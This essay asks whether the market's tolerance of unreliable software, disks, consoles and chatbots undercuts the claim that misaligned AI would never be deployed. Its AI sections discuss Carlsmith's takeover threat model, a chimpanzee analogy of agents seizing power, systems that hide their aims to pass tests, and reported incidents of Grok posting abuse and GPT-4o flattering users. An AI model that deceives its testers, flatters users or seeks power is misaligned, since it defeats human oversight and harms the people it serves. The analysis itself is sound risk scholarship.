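# Market tolerance of unreliable software and technologies as precedent for AI

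## The claim that unreliable AI would not be deployed

Most widely used technologies fail some of the time. People keep using programs that crash, cars that break down and chatbots that confidently give false answers. This record is relevant to a debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some researchers worry that a future AI system could pursue aims its makers never gave it and do great harm in the process. A common reply is that such a system would never be deployed, because companies want to sell products that work and customers would not use a system that failed to do as they asked. If the reply is right, ordinary self-interest removes much of the danger. The history of software, cars and generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code on request) can be used to test it, by comparing how often these products failed with how many people used them anyway.

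The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the strongest recent case that unreliable AI would not be deployed in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that before organisations let a system make consequential decisions, they try it on tasks where errors do little harm, and give it more important work only if it performs well. They regard this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology. Their example is a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took the order literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. On their view, a machine that misinterprets its instructions badly enough to endanger the world would already have failed at a minor task.

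### Where deployment enters the argument for catastrophe

The reply is to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which sets out the case for catastrophe as a chain of six premises: (1) by 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people and resources; (2) people will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power against their designers' wishes than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this will grow until nearly all of humanity has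 permanently lost control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5 percent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 percent a year later.

The middle premises of Carlsmith's argument involve deployment. A system is deployed when it moves out of development and testing into a position where it affects the world, even if only through people who follow its advice. Carlsmith notes that this can happen gradually. The language model GPT-3 went first to a few users and then to more, through an interface that its developer still controlled. If nobody ever deployed a dangerous system, the argument would fail at this point, with one exception that Carlsmith allows: a system might break out of its test environment and gain influence without anyone having decided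 to release it.

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, which is a different fault from being bad at a task. If an AI designed to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price, Carlsmith would call its behaviour unintended but not misaligned, since it was trying to do what its designer wanted. He compares the two faults to an employee who gives a bad presentation and an employee who steals from the company. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly counts a harmful output as a mistake if the system did not know that the output would lead to harm its developer did not intend. The report sets mistakes aside because severe harm seems much less likely to come from them than from misuse or misalignment.

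Engineers usually express unreliability as a failure rate, the share of uses, units or miles in which a product does not do what it should. A misaligned system could have a very low failure rate, because it might almost always do what its users ask and depart from their wishes only when it had an unusual opportunity to do so. Customers who avoid products with high failure rates will therefore avoid some misaligned systems but not others.

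### Planes, cleaning robots and clever chimpanzees

Carlsmith begins his discussion of deployment with this reply. He notes that when a technology is hard to make safe, people adjust how they use it. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying, especially after the first accidents, so planes would not crash constantly. If nobody could give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, companies would struggle to profit from them, and the world would not fill up with robots that kill their owners' cats. Firms also pay for safety failures, as Boeing did after the crashes of its 737 MAX, and anyone who creates a doomsday virus has a strong personal reason to keep it contained.

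He therefore concedes that we should not expect anyone to deploy a system on purpose if misalignment makes it obviously not useful. An AI that could not follow instructions sensibly, or that immediately started hacking its own reward system, would be of little use to anyone, and even incautious developers test a system extensively before they release it.

He worries about a system that passes its tests. Tests show only how a system behaves on the inputs its testers thought to try. After release it meets other inputs in a changing world, and it may gain knowledge and abilities it lacked in the laboratory. Developers who do not understand its inner workings have little basis for predicting what it will do then, and a system capable of deception would make their tests even less informative. The tests will also have shown everyone how useful the system is, which makes it harder to withhold.

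Carlsmith illustrates the temptation to deploy unreliable AI with an imaginary species of chimpanzee. Scientists engineer the chimpanzees to be far cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for low-stakes intellectual work. The chimpanzees could also design vaccines, cure cancers and devise winning military or business strategies, and would do so for the right rewards. However, they do not care about helping people for its own sake, and in some circumstances they would seize power for themselves. Then a pandemic starts, and the chimpanzees could rapidly design a vaccine. Other people want to use them to win a senate race or make a billion dollars. Those who refuse to use the chimpanzees fall behind those who do. As more people use them, the chimpanzees gain more real influence, and eventually some of them get an opportunity to take power.

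The users in this story may know, or strongly suspect, what the chimpanzees would do given the right opportunity, and they use the animals anyway. This is the analogy's strength as a reply to people who expect caution to prevail. It doesn't show that AI systems will want power, because Carlsmith assumes from the start that the chimpanzees do.

The decision to deploy can also take a more formal shape. In Carlsmith's simplified model, developers weigh the costs and benefits of release by how probable they think it is that the system is aligned. Call that probability p. Let B be the developers' gain if the system is aligned and C their net loss if it is not, and suppose that shelving the system would bring them nothing. Deployment then looks worthwhile to them whenever

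pB > (1 − p)C.

If an AI system has a 95% chance of working as intended, the expected benefit of deploying it exceeds the expected loss until the loss from failure is nineteen times the gain from success. The people deciding may estimate that loss to be smaller than outsiders would like. A misaligned system might earn money or help cure diseases for some time before it misbehaved, and its developers might expect to contain the trouble. They also count only the losses that matter to them. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, where most of the harm falls on others, but adds that a large enough AI failure would harm the decision-makers too.

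The reply also holds only if every developer able to build such a system would lose more than it gained by deploying it. Carlsmith expects the number of these developers to grow, and with it the chance that one of them is overconfident or careless. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the same point against Narayanan and Kapoor. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users set the speed of adoption, not the most cautious institutions. The group's leading example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. An untested update led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. Its owners took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people continued to ask it factual questions.

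The Grok episode is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor than it looks, because replying to strangers on a social network is not the kind of consequential decision they had in mind. The AI Futures Project also makes a stronger point, that doctors and lawyers started using chatbots on their own, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve. Testing in stages works only where someone checks the results at each stage. But competition does not always make products less safe. Carlsmith points out that drug companies also race to be first and do not all cut corners, possibly because regulation, liability and the market stop them.

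### Yann LeCun and the jet airliner

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, stated the claim more bluntly. In 2023, as chief AI scientist at Meta, he wrote on Twitter that, at worst, people would not find a good way to make advanced AI systems safe, "and we won't deploy them." That June, he told a press event in Paris that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," as Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). He added that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented the turbojet.

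LeCun's rule protects the public only from systems whose makers "realize" the danger. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems whose makers have tested them and liked the results, or who see some danger and judge the risk worth taking.

LeCun developed the aircraft comparison in an interview from the same year, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He said that people who fear a slightly faulty superintelligence would take over as soon as someone switched it on were imagining engineers who built the first transatlantic jet in 1960, skipped the tests, put a thousand people aboard and hoped for the best. Airliners, he said, became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering." He expected AI to become safe in the same way, with objectives built into its design so that it could not produce an output that violated them. At this point the magazine's editors inserted a note that the trial and error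 behind modern aviation safety had "resulted in thousands of passenger deaths over the years."

LeCun is right that nobody sells tickets for a wholly untested jet. But airlines carried paying passengers throughout the decades of fine-tuning, in planes much less safe than today's. The aviation example therefore shows people deploying a dangerous technology early and making it reliable while it was in service. LeCun seems to accept this pattern in general. On Twitter he described the normal life of a new technology as a prototype, a small trial, a limited deployment, repairs and then wider deployment, so some of the public use the product before its makers have fixed it.

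In the TIME interview, LeCun recalled an example from his own company. Five years earlier, Facebook's automatic detection of hate speech was at about 25 percent, and it worked mainly in languages with plenty of training data. Facebook used it anyway. It had no human moderators for many of the world's languages, so the alternative to a poor detector was no moderation. Asked about the misuse of openly released AI models, he replied that the benefits of a technology can be so large that "you might want to live with those risks." He conceded that this trade-off does not hold for anyone who believes the risks are existential, which he does not.

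His opinion has not softened since he left Meta. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun, now executive chairman of AMI Labs, called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and wrong. At the VivaTech conference, he dismissed catastrophic security scenarios by saying that people had fixed the spam and scams that came with email, according to the French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Whether people have fixed them is debatable, but email spread around the world despite them.

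### Whether making AI useful also makes it aligned

Supporters of a related, more optimistic view expect developers to solve alignment in the ordinary course of building a good product, so that there would be few misaligned systems to hold back. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates the idea with a cleaning robot that also tries to disempower its owner. Such a robot would be a poor purchase, so on this view the market pushes its makers to remove the tendency.

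The claim has some merit. Carlsmith notes that GPT-3 held a good deal of medical knowledge that users found hard to access, partly because its developers had trained it to predict text rather than to help users. A version trained to do what users wanted would have been both better aligned and easier to sell. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the training rewards the answers they prefer. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two critics of the case for catastrophe quoted by 80,000 Hours, argue that secret murder plots do nothing to improve a model's performance on the tasks people train it for, so there is no reason for training to produce them. Even so, both put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1 percent.

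Commercial pressure, though, acts on the behaviour that customers and testers can see. 80,000 Hours argues that if a system could hide its aims, a company rushing to release its next model might ship it because it looked like a useful and harmless product. Visible faults can also reach the public, even when a company has strong commercial reasons to prevent them. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users absurdly and praised even reckless ideas, and the company acknowledged a major failure.

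### The broad claim and the narrow claim

People in this dispute easily shift between two claims. The broad claim is that nobody will deploy an AI system known to be unreliable. The narrow claim is that nobody will deliberately deploy one so unreliable that it is clearly not useful.

Carlsmith accepts the narrow claim, which is hard to dispute, since a developer gains nothing by releasing a product that no one can use. But it gives little reassurance about the systems he fears, which are useful almost by definition. The broad claim would be much more reassuring, and LeCun's remarks come close to it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a more moderate view, that people demand more reliability when the stakes are higher.

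Software, cars and chatbots are mainly evidence about the broad claim. If millions of people adopted a product whose failures were public knowledge, the broad claim is wrong about that product. This does not refute the narrow claim, because those people evidently found the product useful. Products whose failures killed people are also some evidence against the moderate claim.

Some researchers no longer treat complete reliability as a condition of release. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) discuss robots that keep learning and may acquire behaviour their designers never foresaw. They argue that full alignment is impossible in theory and in practice, because somebody has to choose which values the robot follows, that choice may leave out some people's views, values change over time, and engineers may be unable to encode them in all their complexity. This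 standard is demanding, since a system could fall short of it and still do exactly what its designers intended, which is all that Carlsmith asks of an aligned system.

Van Lier and colleagues' practical proposal does not depend on the impossibility argument. A playground builder cannot guarantee that no child will fall, so the builder limits the height of the climbing frame, softens the ground and removes sharp edges. Van Lier and colleagues would treat robots the same way and accept the risk of harm that remains after every precaution, provided that it is limited and justified and that the assessment stays open to revision. A developer who followed this advice would knowingly release an imperfect system, and any dispute would be over how much imperfection is acceptable. Buyers of software and cars have long decided for themselves how much unreliability to accept.

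## How users weigh a product's benefits against its failures

A buyer can still benefit from an unreliable product if the gains from its successes exceed the losses from its failures and no available alternative is better. The rule below expresses this in symbols, with invented numbers as an illustration. Few customers do such arithmetic, but the rule shows which facts about a product matter and how much.

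### A simple adoption rule

Imagine a bookkeeper who is thinking of using a program to process invoices. Let B be the value to her of an invoice that the program gets right, p the program's failure rate (here, the share of invoices it gets wrong) and L her loss when a wrong invoice goes out. In Carlsmith's model of deployment, p stood for the chance that a system was aligned; here it stands for the chance of failure. If she doesn't check the results, each invoice she gives the program is worth on average

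(1 − p)B − pL.

She could also do the work by hand or hire someone. Let V be the value of her best alternative, after its own costs and mistakes. The program is the better choice when (1 − p)B − pL is greater than V, which is the same as

p < (B − V) / (B + L).

The right-hand side is her tolerance threshold, the highest failure rate at which she still does better with the program than with the best alternative.

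Suppose B is $10 and V is $2. If a mistake costs her $30, the threshold is 8/40, or 20%, so she would be right to use a program that spoiled one invoice in six. If a mistake costs $500, the threshold drops to about 1.6%, and at $5,000 it drops to about 0.16%. Once L is much larger than B, a tenfold rise in L cuts the threshold to about a tenth.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people demand more reliability when the stakes are higher follows from this. But the bookkeeper can give the program the small invoices and handle the large ones herself, so even a program that fails 5% of the time may get plenty of use.

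The threshold also depends on her alternative. If her present method is nearly as good as the program (V is $9), the threshold for a $30 loss falls from 20% to 2.5%. If she has no alternative (V is zero), it rises to 25%. Facebook had almost no alternative when it used a poor hate-speech detector in languages for which it had no moderators. Similarly, early motorists' alternative to a car was a horse.

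Under this rule, the narrow claim covers only products whose failure rate exceeds the threshold for every job. The broad claim is false for any product that people know is unreliable but whose failure rate is below the threshold for at least one job. The failure rate alone is not enough to identify those products.

### Checking the results

The bookkeeper can also check the program's work. Let c be the cost of checking one invoice and q the share of failures that her checking catches. Assume that a caught failure is worth nothing to her but does no harm. Each invoice is then worth

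(1 − p)B − p(1 − q)L − c.

If a program fails on 5% of invoices and each uncaught failure loses a user $500, then without checks she gains an average of $9.50 per invoice from the correct ones and loses $25 from the wrong ones, leaving her $15.50 worse off. If she spends $1 per invoice on a check that catches 90% of failures, her average loss from wrong invoices falls to $2.50. She then ends up $6 better off per invoice, compared with $2 from the alternative, even though the program fails three times too often for her to use it without checks.

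The same check, at the same price, raises the threshold at every level of loss:

| Loss from an uncaught failure | Threshold without checks | Threshold with checks |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 20% | 54% |
| $500 | 1.6% | 12% |
| $5,000 | 0.16% | 1.4% |

This depends on the check being cheap and catching enough failures. In the $500 example, she should go back to the alternative if a check costs more than $5 or catches fewer than 74% of failures. Checking by redoing the whole invoice by hand would probably cost too much. If an uncaught failure costs $5,000 and the program fails 5% of the time, a check that catches 90% of failures is no longer enough. She loses $16.50 per invoice even after checking, and would need to catch more than 97% of failures to make the program worthwhile.

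Checking can also cost more than it saves. A check saves pqL on average and costs c, so with a $500 loss it pays for itself only if the program fails more than once in 450 invoices. In practice, people tend to check less as failures become rarer, whether or not checking still saves money.

### Cheap disks and spare copies

Computer storage is a good example because engineers have measured how often disks fail and built a safeguard into the product. In the 1980s the personal computer created a market for small, cheap disks. In 1988 Patterson, Gibson and Katz proposed in *A Case for Redundant Arrays of Inexpensive Disks (RAID)* that large computers use many of these instead of one big, expensive disk. Seventy-five of them would hold as much as IBM's best mainframe disk and could move data twelve times as fast, for less money and power.

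The difficulty was reliability. The manufacturer rated each small disk to run an average of 30,000 hours before failing. At that rate, one disk would fail every 300 hours, or less than two weeks, in an array of a hundred, and about every day in an array of a thousand. Patterson and colleagues concluded that large arrays without protection were "too unreliable to be useful", which is the condition the narrow claim describes.

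They made the arrays useful without improving the disks. In their cheaper designs, each group of ten data disks has one check disk. For every position on the ten disks, the check disk records whether the number of ones is odd or even. If one disk fails, the other nine hold four ones at some position, and the check disk has recorded an odd total, then the missing digit must have been a one. The system repeats this for every position to rebuild the lost disk's contents on a replacement.

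The array now loses data only if a second disk in the same group fails before the replacement is ready. Patterson and colleagues assumed that replacing a disk takes one hour. With 100 data disks and 10 check disks, a disk fails about every 273 hours. The chance that one of the ten others in its group fails within the next hour is 10 in 30,000, or 1 in 3,000. The array should therefore lose data about once in 273 × 3,000 hours, or roughly 820,000 hours, which is more than 90 years. Without the extra 10 percent of disks, it would fail about every two weeks.

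An older method, mirroring, keeps a second copy of every disk. By the same calculation it would lose data only once in 4.5 million hours, but it doubles the number of disks. According to the Computer History Museum's *1988*, mirroring was already well known, and the new paper attracted commercial suppliers to disk arrays.

These very long times assume quick replacement. If a replacement takes a day instead of an hour, 820,000 hours becomes about 34,000, or less than four years. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which Patterson and colleagues acknowledged might not hold in an earthquake or a power surge. They left software and most of the electronics out of their estimate. Spare copies give little protection against a fault they all share, so running a second copy of a faulty program will usually produce the same wrong answer.

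It also helps that a broken disk is easy to notice. Patterson and colleagues described a design in which the array had to identify the faulty disk itself, and it needed four check disks for every ten data disks. When the disk's controller reported the fault, one check disk was enough.

Disks have improved greatly since 1988, but companies now use so many that failures are routine. The storage company Backblaze has published the failure rates of its drives for more than 13 years. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) reports 1,498 failures among 354,415 drives between April and June 2026, or about one every hour and a half. The annualized failure rate was 1.73%, the highest for some time. Backblaze (2026) reported a rate of 1.36% for 2025. The 1988 rating of 30,000 hours implied about 29 failures a year for every 100 disks.

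Failure rates varied widely between models. The highest annualized rate was 9.33%, for a Seagate model whose drives averaged more than eight years old, though Backblaze had fewer than a thousand of them. The company was also still running nearly 9,700 drives of a model that failed at 7.63%. Several models had no failures during the quarter.

Doyle's figures count broken drives, not lost files, so they don't measure how well Backblaze protects its customers' data. Backblaze publishes how often its drives fail and still sells storage built from them. A person who keeps the only copy of her family photographs on one of these drives faces the same failure rate as Backblaze, but loses much more when that drive fails. She has reason to want a more reliable drive, though keeping a copy on a second one would be more sensible.

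### The Xbox 360

Microsoft launched the Xbox 360 in November 2005. Many of the consoles stopped working and displayed three flashing red lights, a fault players named the "Red Ring of Death". Few people keep a spare console, so owners had to deal with the failure in other ways. Microsoft did not publish a failure rate, and the available estimates come from outsiders.

The most useful estimate of console failure rates is from SquareTrade, a company that sells warranties. It examined about 2,500 Xbox 360s, 2,500 PlayStation 3s and 11,000 Wiis, all bought new. Within two years of purchase, 23.7% of the Xbox 360s, 10% of the PlayStation 3s and 2.7% of the Wiis had failed, according to GameSpot's *Xbox 360 failure rate 23.7%, PS3 10%, Wii 2.7%*. About half of the Xbox failures were red rings.

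Part of the gap reflects how much people played. A survey by Nielsen found that owners used the Xbox for 1,191 minutes a month, the PlayStation for 1,053 and the Wii for 516. If SquareTrade's customers played about as much, the Xbox failed roughly four times as often as the Wii per hour of play, compared with nine times as often per console. It still failed about twice as often per hour as the PlayStation. SquareTrade's sample also covers only people who bought an extra warranty, and the company had a commercial interest in publicising breakdowns.

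The magazine *Game Informer* found a much higher failure rate when it surveyed 5,000 of its subscribers. GameSpot's *Xbox 360 failure rate = 54.2%?* reported that more than half of the Xbox owners surveyed had had a console fail. This is probably too high for owners in general. Subscribers to a games magazine play a lot, and 40% of the Xbox owners in the survey said they played for three to five hours a day. People whose console had failed may also have been more likely to answer.

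Only 3.8% of the survey's respondents said the failures had convinced them not to buy a replacement from Microsoft, while 36.4% of Xbox owners said they had needed to buy a second console. A PlayStation offers much less to someone who already owns many Xbox games than to a new customer. In terms of the rule, her V is low, so she will tolerate a higher failure rate.

In July 2007 Microsoft acknowledged "an unacceptable number of repairs" and extended the warranty for red-ring failures to three years (Microsoft, 2007). It promised to pay for repair and shipping, and to refund customers who had already paid for repairs. Microsoft recorded a charge of $1.06 billion for expected warranty costs, returned products and reductions in the value of its inventory, or about $90 for each of the 11.6 million consoles it had shipped by then.

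A warranty greatly reduces the owner's loss when a console fails, even though it doesn't make failure less likely. Suppose an Xbox 360 has a 12% chance of a red ring failure within two years, as SquareTrade estimated, and costs $300 to replace. Without a warranty, the buyer's expected loss is $36. If Microsoft repairs the console for free and she loses only $40 worth of enjoyment while she waits, her expected loss is less than $5. That $31 difference could easily decide which console she buys.

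Xbox 360 sales grew throughout. Microsoft's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports shipments of 5.0 million consoles in the year to June 2006, 6.6 million the next year and 8.7 million in the year after the warranty announcement. By the start of 2009, the total had reached 28 million, over 8 million more than the PlayStation 3, according to Microsoft's *Xbox 360 Records Its Biggest Year Ever* (2009). Microsoft had sold more than 80 million by the time it stopped production in 2016, according to Fortune (2016).

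The Xbox 360's 80 million sales don't show that buyers knowingly accepted a one-in-four chance of failure. The first 11.6 million consoles left the factory before Microsoft admitted the problem, and most later buyers got a more reliable machine. GameSpot reported that first-year failures had fallen below 4% since the third quarter of 2008, and that fewer than 1% of 500 consoles bought in 2009 had suffered a red ring.

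The best evidence of tolerance comes from July 2007 to June 2008, when the defect was public knowledge. SquareTrade saw first-year failures reach 10% in the first half of 2008, yet Microsoft shipped about a third more consoles than in the year before. The rise had other causes, including the release of the popular game *Halo 3*. The console still sold despite a well-known defect, but repairs were free, and the shipments don't show what would have happened without them.

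In GamesRadar+'s *Former Microsoft exec says if Xbox hadn't shelled out $1.15 billion*, Peter Moore, who led Xbox at the time, says that without the repair programme, "I'm not sure the Xbox brand would be around today." Moore is not a neutral judge of his own division's decisions, but his guess fits the rule. Customers tolerated the defect partly because Microsoft paid for most of its consequences.

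### Failure rates that buyers cannot see

The adoption rule assumes that the buyer knows p, but early Xbox customers did not. According to Warranty Week (2007), Microsoft vice president Todd Holmdahl told the *San Jose Mercury News* in June 2007 that "we don't have a high defect rate". Two weeks later the company announced its billion-dollar charge. Microsoft had claimed a failure rate of 3% to 5%, according to Digital Trends. SquareTrade's first estimate was 16.4%, and some retailers had apparently reported one in three.

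A mistake of this size can reverse the decision. If the bookkeeper believes that her program fails on 1% of invoices, and a failure costs $500, she expects to gain $4.90 per invoice by not checking. If the true rate is 5%, she loses an average of $15.50 per invoice. Sales to customers who make this mistake are poor evidence of how much unreliability people will accept.

When buyers cannot judge quality, good products can disappear from the market. The economist George Akerlof made this argument in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of second-hand cars. Suppose that half the cars for sale are worth $10,000 and the other half, the lemons, are worth $4,000. Sellers know which is which. Buyers know only the average value, so they offer no more than $7,000. Their suspicion is justified, but it drives out the good cars, whose owners refuse to sell at that price. Only lemons remain,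 and buyers soon learn to offer $4,000.

Akerlof pointed to guarantees as one remedy because they move the risk of a hidden fault from the buyer to the seller. Microsoft's warranty did this for the Xbox 360. A customer in 2008 did not need to know how often consoles developed the "red ring" fault if Microsoft would repair any that did.

Customers can also learn a failure rate by using the product, but this works much better for common failures than for rare ones. The bookkeeper would soon notice a program that got one invoice in twenty wrong. If a program instead fails on one invoice in 500, in a job where each failure costs $5,000, its 0.2% failure rate is above her threshold of 0.16%, so she should not use it unchecked. But if she tries it on 100 invoices first, there is an 82% chance that it will get them all right.

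The rule also leaves out losses to other people, so a product may benefit its user on balance and still do more harm than good overall.

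## "Worse is better": why simple, flawed software spread

Software designers can save themselves work by leaving awkward cases for other people to handle. Richard Gabriel's *The Rise of Worse is Better* is the best-known explanation of why such software succeeds. Gabriel ran Lucid, a company that sold tools for Lisp, a programming language popular with artificial-intelligence researchers. By 1989 the Lisp business was struggling, while the operating system Unix and its language, C, were spreading widely. Gabriel thought Lisp was clearly the better language. When someone asked him why people believed otherwise, he joked that "worse is better", then tried to make up an argument for it.

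He gave the argument as a talk in Cambridge in March 1990. The audience of Lisp programmers was silent at first, then disagreed strongly, and he put the paper away. About a year later a new employee found it among his files and sent part of it to friends. They passed it on to programmers at Bell Labs, the New Jersey laboratory that had created Unix, and large companies soon asked for copies. The magazine *AI Expert* published it in June 1991.

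### Two styles of design

Gabriel calls his own community's style "the right thing" and associates it with MIT and Stanford. He calls the rival style "worse is better", or the New Jersey approach. Designers of both kinds want the same four qualities but rank them differently:

| Quality | The right thing | Worse is better |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | A simple interface matters more than simple code inside | Simple code inside matters more than a simple interface, and more than anything else |
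| Correctness | The program must be correct in everything a user can observe, without exception | The same, except that it is slightly better to be simple than correct |
| Consistency | As important as correctness | Can give way to simplicity, though dropping rare cases is better |
| Completeness | The program must cover all reasonably expected cases | The program should cover them, but any other quality can take priority |

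Gabriel admits that he exaggerated the New Jersey style to make it look bad. Even his exaggerated version requires correctness almost as strictly as the rival style does. The two styles differ most on completeness, which a New Jersey designer must sacrifice whenever it would complicate the code, and on who should deal with the remaining complications.

### An interrupted system call

Gabriel's main example is a conversation between a programmer from MIT and one from Berkeley who worked on Unix. *Lisp Celebrities and Computing History from Worse Is Better* (Lee, 2011) identifies them as Daniel Weinreb and Bill Joy, citing Weinreb's blog.

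They were discussing what should happen when something interrupts a system call, which is a program's request for the operating system to do a job. For example, a program might be waiting for the system to read from the keyboard when the user resizes the window or presses control-C, and the program has to respond before any data has arrived. To resume a program later, a computer normally saves the program counter, which records the instruction the program has reached. But the whole system call is a single instruction in the program, so the program counter doesn't show how much of the call the operating system has completed.

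The MIT programmer thought the system should undo its partial work and set the counter back to the instruction that made the call. The program would then repeat the call when it resumed, and its author would never have to think about interruptions. He had looked for code in Unix that did this and found none. The Unix programmer replied that his colleagues knew about the problem. In Unix, the call ends and returns an error code, and the program has to check for that error and try again. The Unix programmer considered the MIT solution too complex and said that other programmers could easily add the check and retry.

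This saved Unix's developers a great deal of work. *Worse is Better is Worse*, which Gabriel published under the name Nickieben Bourbaki, puts the MIT solution at about a hundred pages of assembly language, full of places where a small slip could cause a serious error. The Unix solution needed hardly any code. But many programmers left out the test, so, according to Bourbaki, a Unix program might crash if a user pressed control-C and then resumed it.

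Other programmers were still working around this decision about four decades later. *PEP 475* (Natali and Stinner, 2014), a proposal to change the programming language Python, reported that Python's standard library repeated the same test and retry loop at every call that handled interruptions. Only a few parts of the library handled them, and fixing one part usually took several years. Strictly speaking, even a program that only printed "Hello World" needed the loop. In February 2015 Python's developers moved the retry into the lowest layer of the library, so that other programmers no longer had to write it. Perl, Java and Go already worked this way.

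The loop can also be hard to write. Android's *EINTR*, a guide named after the Unix error code, tells programmers never to retry an interrupted request to close a file. On Linux the first request may have worked, and another part of the program may since have opened a different file under the same number, so a second request would close the wrong file. A program that restarts a one-minute time limit after every interruption could also wait forever if interruptions arrive at least once a minute. The Unix design does help programmers who interrupt calls on purpose, because an automatic retry would get in their way.

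Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the MIT solution would take the Unix team 1,000 hours, while the simple one adds an hour of work to every other program people write. Once they have written more than 1,000 programs, the simple solution has taken more labour overall, and the extra work keeps growing as the system becomes more successful. The Unix team might still choose the simple solution, because other programmers do that extra work and hardly any of their programs exist when the team makes the choice.

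### From half a system to a standard

Gabriel argues that simple code also helps a system to spread. It takes less time to write, is easy to adapt to new types of computer, and needs little memory and processing power. He points out that half of all computers at any given time are worse than the median, and Unix and C, which he called "the ultimate computer viruses," ran well on those machines. He estimated that they provided 50 to 80 percent of what people wanted from an operating system and a language. Programs written for them were also easy to move to other types of computer.

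Meanwhile, designers who insist on "the right thing" finish late or struggle to make it fast. Gabriel's first example is Common Lisp, a large version of Lisp that does almost everything. The last 20 percent of such a system takes 80 percent of the effort, and the result runs well only on the most advanced hardware. His second example is Scheme, a small, elegant version that takes a very long time to design and that few programmers are skilled enough to make fast.

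Once the simpler system is everywhere, Gabriel expects users to get used to its shortcomings and expect less. Then, because so many people depend on it, some of them will improve it until it is almost the right thing. He says that in 1987 Lisp compilers, the programs that translate Lisp into machine instructions, were about as good as C compilers, but that many more experts wanted to improve the C ones.

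The first step fits the adoption rule well. Someone whose computer is too weak to run Common Lisp may have no good alternative to C, so she has good reason to accept a language with obvious gaps. Gabriel's claim that users then lower their standards has less support, because people who put up with Unix may never have had anything better. The history of interrupted calls partly supports the last step. The improvement did come, but Python programmers waited until 2015 for it, and it came from Python's developers rather than Unix's.

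Gabriel also says that the first version "has to be basically good" or it will not spread, a condition that people who repeat the slogan tend to leave out. This is close to the narrow claim, which rules out only plainly useless systems. He warns readers not to conclude that C was the right language for AI software, because C was not basically right for that purpose.

### Missing features and wrong answers

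Gabriel was mostly defending programs that lack many features but are very reliable at what they do. In *Models of Software Acceptance*, a talk from the mid-1990s, he advised developers to make their software "bug-free", and to leave out features if that was the only way to do it. The success of Unix is therefore better evidence that people will accept incomplete software than that they will accept software that often fails. The interrupted call is an exception, because the designers knew about this fault and left it for others to handle.

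Other people have used the slogan to defend actual bugs. One comment on C2 Wiki's *Worse Is Better*, a discussion page for programmers, compares two hypothetical products that cost the same. The first has four features, each of which makes 10 mistakes per 10,000 items. The second makes only 3 per feature, but its developers had time for just two features. Its customers do the other two jobs themselves, perhaps with a spreadsheet, and make 40 mistakes per 10,000 items on each. A customer who puts 10,000 items through all four jobs ends up with 40 mistakes with the first product and 86 with the second.

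The argument is sensible and shows how a customer's alternative can make an error-prone product worth buying. But it reverses Gabriel's priorities. His New Jersey designer would cut features to keep the code simple, while the developers of the winning product here added features and accepted more errors.

### Cheap machines and cheap licences

Gabriel harshly criticized his own argument. Writing as Bourbaki, a supposed old friend, he argued that Unix had never beaten a better system in a fair contest. Unix spread from the PDP-11, a small computer that a researcher could buy with a modest grant. The main alternative on that machine, Bourbaki wrote, was RT-11, a much worse operating system. The systems that Lisp programmers admired ran on the PDP-10, an expensive computer for a different group of customers. The PDP-11's successor, the VAX, arrived at a fifth of the PDP-10's price, and Unix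 ran on that too. On this account, people bought the cheap machines for reasons other than Unix, and Unix benefited from their popularity.

Bourbaki exaggerates how little competition Unix had, since many PDP-11 owners used other operating systems from the machine's manufacturer. The hardware explanation is also partly compatible with the original thesis, because Unix could benefit from cheap machines only if it was small enough to run on them and simple enough to move from one to the next. But if the PDP-11 had sold badly, simple code alone would probably not have made Unix a standard.

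Licensing probably mattered as well. A 1956 antitrust settlement kept AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, from selling computers and software as an ordinary business. AT&T licensed Unix to universities cheaply and included the source code, so staff and students could study and change the system. Joy's work at Berkeley grew out of this arrangement. Simple code is easier to study and change, but only if its owner shares it. Unix was simple, cheap and open to inspection, and it ran on popular machines, so we cannot tell from its history alone how much each advantage contributed.

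### Better by whose standard?

In *Is Worse Really Better?* (1992), Gabriel answered Bourbaki under his own name. He suggested, among other things, that admirers of the right thing had been measuring quality incorrectly and that their systems were not really better. Jim Waldo, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, developed a similar objection in "Worse is worse" in 2003. C produced faster programs than Lisp, was easier to master and ran on cheaper machines. Gabriel had given these qualities little weight, but many programmers cared about them. Waldo similarly argued that VHS beat Betamax, despite a poorer picture, because its tapes held longer programmes and worked in cheaper machines.

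Waldo also worried that the slogan encouraged developers to sell shoddy products and to assume that customers were too stupid to want anything better. Bourbaki had already called Gabriel's advice to release half of the right thing "corrosive" for young designers. BSSw, a website about scientific software, suggests that Gabriel may have given credibility to an approach he meant to criticise.

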